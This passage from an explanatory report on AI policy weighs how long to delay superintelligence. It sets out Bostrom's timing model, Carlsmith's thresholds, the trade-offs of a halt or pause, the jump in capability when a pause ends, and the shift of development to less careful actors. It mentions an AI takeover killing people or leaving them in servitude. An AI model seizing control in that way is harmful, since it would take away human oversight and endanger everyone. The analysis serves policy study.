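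| AI would cure diseases but not slow ageing (counting years of life) | 0.19 points |
| AI would let everyone live for many centuries (counting years of life) | 0.76 points |
| Future generations matter far more than present lives | About 0.1 points |

Most people who die in a given year are old. If AI cured their diseases without slowing ageing, they might gain ten years each, while the average person would lose about 40 years in a catastrophe. This difference is why the third threshold is so low. If AI also stopped ageing, an 85-year-old who died just before that happened would lose as many years as a child who died in a catastrophe.

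If cures take ten years to reach everyone, starting a year later still delays them by a year for each person, so slow medical trials don't by themselves lower the threshold.

Extinction would also prevent future people from being born. If they were ten times as numerous as those alive now and counted equally, the threshold would fall to about 0.07 points. But a delay leaves humanity exposed for longer to other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Carlsmith puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from these at about 0.1% a year. If safe superintelligence would remove them, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk from AI by at least 0.1 points, however much weight future people are given.

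Greenblatt's estimates suggest that delay could easily pass these tests. On the July 2026 figures, moving from Plan D to Plan A cuts the chance of an AI takeover from 45% to 19%, an average of 2.6 points for each of Plan A's ten years. But the plans differ in more than time, and the early years probably help most, so the tenth year might not be worthwhile. A takeover might also leave many people alive. If it killed half of them, a year's delay would have to lower the chance of takeover by about 1.5 points to save as many lives as would be lost by waiting. On the other hand, one reader of Bostrom's paper pointed out that AI could leave people in permanent servitude, which might be worse than death.

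Someone who puts the risk at only 1% could justify about 16 months of delay to remove it completely, counting only the lives of people alive today. Carlsmith criticises supporters of restraint who speak as though a risk that small would be enough to justify restraint, without asking how quickly safety is improving.

### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He starts with a choice between building it immediately and never building it. The average person has about 40 years left to live, but would have about 1,400 if superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Building it would then raise average life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

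He then asks how long to wait while researchers make AI safer. In this model, people die at a constant rate of m₀ = 1/40 a year before superintelligence and m₁ = 1/1,400 after it. The chance of catastrophe starts at p₀ and shrinks continuously at a rate r. The wait that gives people the longest expected lives is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the result is negative, the best choice is to launch at once. These are some of Bostrom's results:

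| Yearly fall in the risk, as a share of what remains | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits come when safety improves at a moderate rate, because waiting achieves little if progress is very slow, and the work is soon done if it is very fast. Even after a long wait, the remaining risk can be high. If the risk that AI kills everyone starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the wait ends after 9.4 years with the risk still at about 19%.

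These results depend heavily on the death rate. A rate of 1 in 40 gives the right average lifespan, but it means 2.5% of people die each year from the start, more than three times the real figure of 0.76%. Carlsmith suspects that 2.5% is much too high, though he hasn't fully worked out why their estimates differ. If the formula uses 0.76%, the best wait for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year is about 11 years instead of eight months. The true answer is probably between the two, because the people alive today will die at a faster rate as they age.

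In a fuller version of the model, Bostrom assumes that safety improves fastest just after developers have a system they could launch, because researchers can then test it and use it in their work. The risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for the next year, then more slowly. In eight scenarios with a starting risk of 50%, the best pause once such a system exists ranged from about four months to four years. Bostrom would therefore move quickly towards such a system and pause before fully deploying it, much as Greenblatt and Clymer would have a company pause late. He also worries that people who saw an early pause achieve nothing would be less willing to pause again. But his advice to move quickly depends on these rates of safety progress, which he chose for illustration.

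Old and sick people have more reason to want an early launch, because they may not live to see a later one. So do poor people, because they have less to lose and more to gain. A policy that gave extra weight to the worst off would therefore usually favour a shorter delay.

### Whose interests count

Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of the model and says he doesn't endorse its moral view as complete. Carlsmith considers the omission glaring when the future of humanity is at stake. Jan Kulveit, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, objects that the model leaves out much of what living people want, which may include their children being happy or the world not ending. Another reader argued that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble humanity's survival on a slim hope of immortality. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the position abhorrent in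 present circumstances.

Bostrom replies that governments already care much more about their living citizens than about people who might exist in future millennia. A defender of his approach cited a survey in which people didn't consider human extinction uniquely bad. But valuing distant generations even modestly can change the answer. If extinction is only twice as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive, the break-even threshold falls from 0.76 points to 0.38.

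Valuing the future doesn't always justify a long delay. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of launching AI against other threats to humanity. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to launch despite a risk of a few per cent.

### What a slowdown would keep

People could still use existing AI during a slowdown, and under most proposals it would keep improving. Amodei expects progress under pacing to "still seem fast". In an interview by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo argues that even AI frozen at its present level would change the world as much as the internet did, over about 20 years. In the *AI 2040* scenario, the economy is growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33. Growth at even a fraction of that rate could end most poverty quickly if governments shared the gains, but the scenario's figures depend heavily on its assumptions about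 robots and automation.

Plan A would also put expert-level AI to work on medicine before superintelligence arrived. If that AI could prevent two-thirds of the deaths that superintelligence could, each further year of waiting would need to cut the risk by only 0.25 points to be worthwhile. Treatments for ageing would help most. Bostrom calculates that if medicine soon slowed age-related decline by 90%, people would lose less from a 50-year wait than from a ten-year wait at today's death rates. But he doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then must reach people around the world.

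A halt would give up more, because under the MIRI draft researchers could use existing models to look for cures but not the expert-level AI that Plan A allows. At today's death rate, about 1.9 billion people, or 23% of the present population, would die during a 30-year halt. If superintelligence could have saved them all, the halt would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by about 23 percentage points to save as many present lives in expectation as it lost.

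Somebody who thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone could accept that loss, but it would be too great for somebody who puts the risk at 10%, even if the halt removed the risk completely. But if future generations count far more than present lives, the main drawback of the halt is 30 years of exposure to other existential dangers, or about 3 percentage points of risk at Carlsmith's rate. The halt could then be worthwhile even at a 10% risk from superintelligence.

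### Progress that jumps when a pause ends

Delay can also make later AI development more dangerous. If companies stopped training better models while chips and algorithms kept improving, they could use all the improvements at once when the pause ended. Suppose the world's computing capacity doubled and algorithms became three times as efficient each year. After a five-year pause, companies would have 32 × 243, or nearly 7,800, times as much effective computing power as before. Several years of progress might then arrive within months, and people would have no time to learn from the models in between. Bostrom warns that, in an extreme case, a pause could last until ordinary computers could run dangerous AI, and nobody could then control who built it.

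If the agreement also stopped research on algorithms, the jump in this example would be 32-fold. If it prevented companies from adding chips as well, there would be almost no jump. MIRI's restrictions on research would therefore reduce the jump from better algorithms, and Davidson's limits on new hardware would reduce the jump from extra chips.

Under Plan A, countries would destroy new data centres if the deal collapsed. A planned end to the deal would be easier to manage because governments could raise the limits gradually. Carlsmith would keep safety requirements at every new level of AI instead of one long pause followed by a race. Amodei's pacing is similar. Companies would keep training better models throughout, so fewer unused improvements would accumulate.

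### Development by less careful people

A pause could also move AI development to companies or countries that take fewer precautions. A national security exemption could push the work into the armed forces, with less public oversight and more emphasis on weapons. Amodei's law and tighter export controls are meant to keep less careful developers from getting ahead.

Bostrom sees advantages in a leading company using its lead to work on safety. This needs no new enforcement authority, and it ends when a competitor catches up, so a less careful developer has little time to get ahead. Leads last only months, though, whereas an international ban could last much longer and bind competitors too, apart from covert projects. But Bostrom thinks a tightly enforced ban would be the most likely to become permanent, because development couldn't continue elsewhere. He suggests that the United States and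 China might instead suspend large training runs for a fixed period, while inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

Binder's model also implies that helping less careful developers make their AI safer could lead them to launch it sooner, while it is still very dangerous. A ruler who cared only about his own survival and power might accept a 20% chance of catastrophe in return for centuries of life, but wait if the chance were 40%. If the chance were 40% and a careful company published a method that halved it, he would launch unless an agreement or a stronger rival could stop him.
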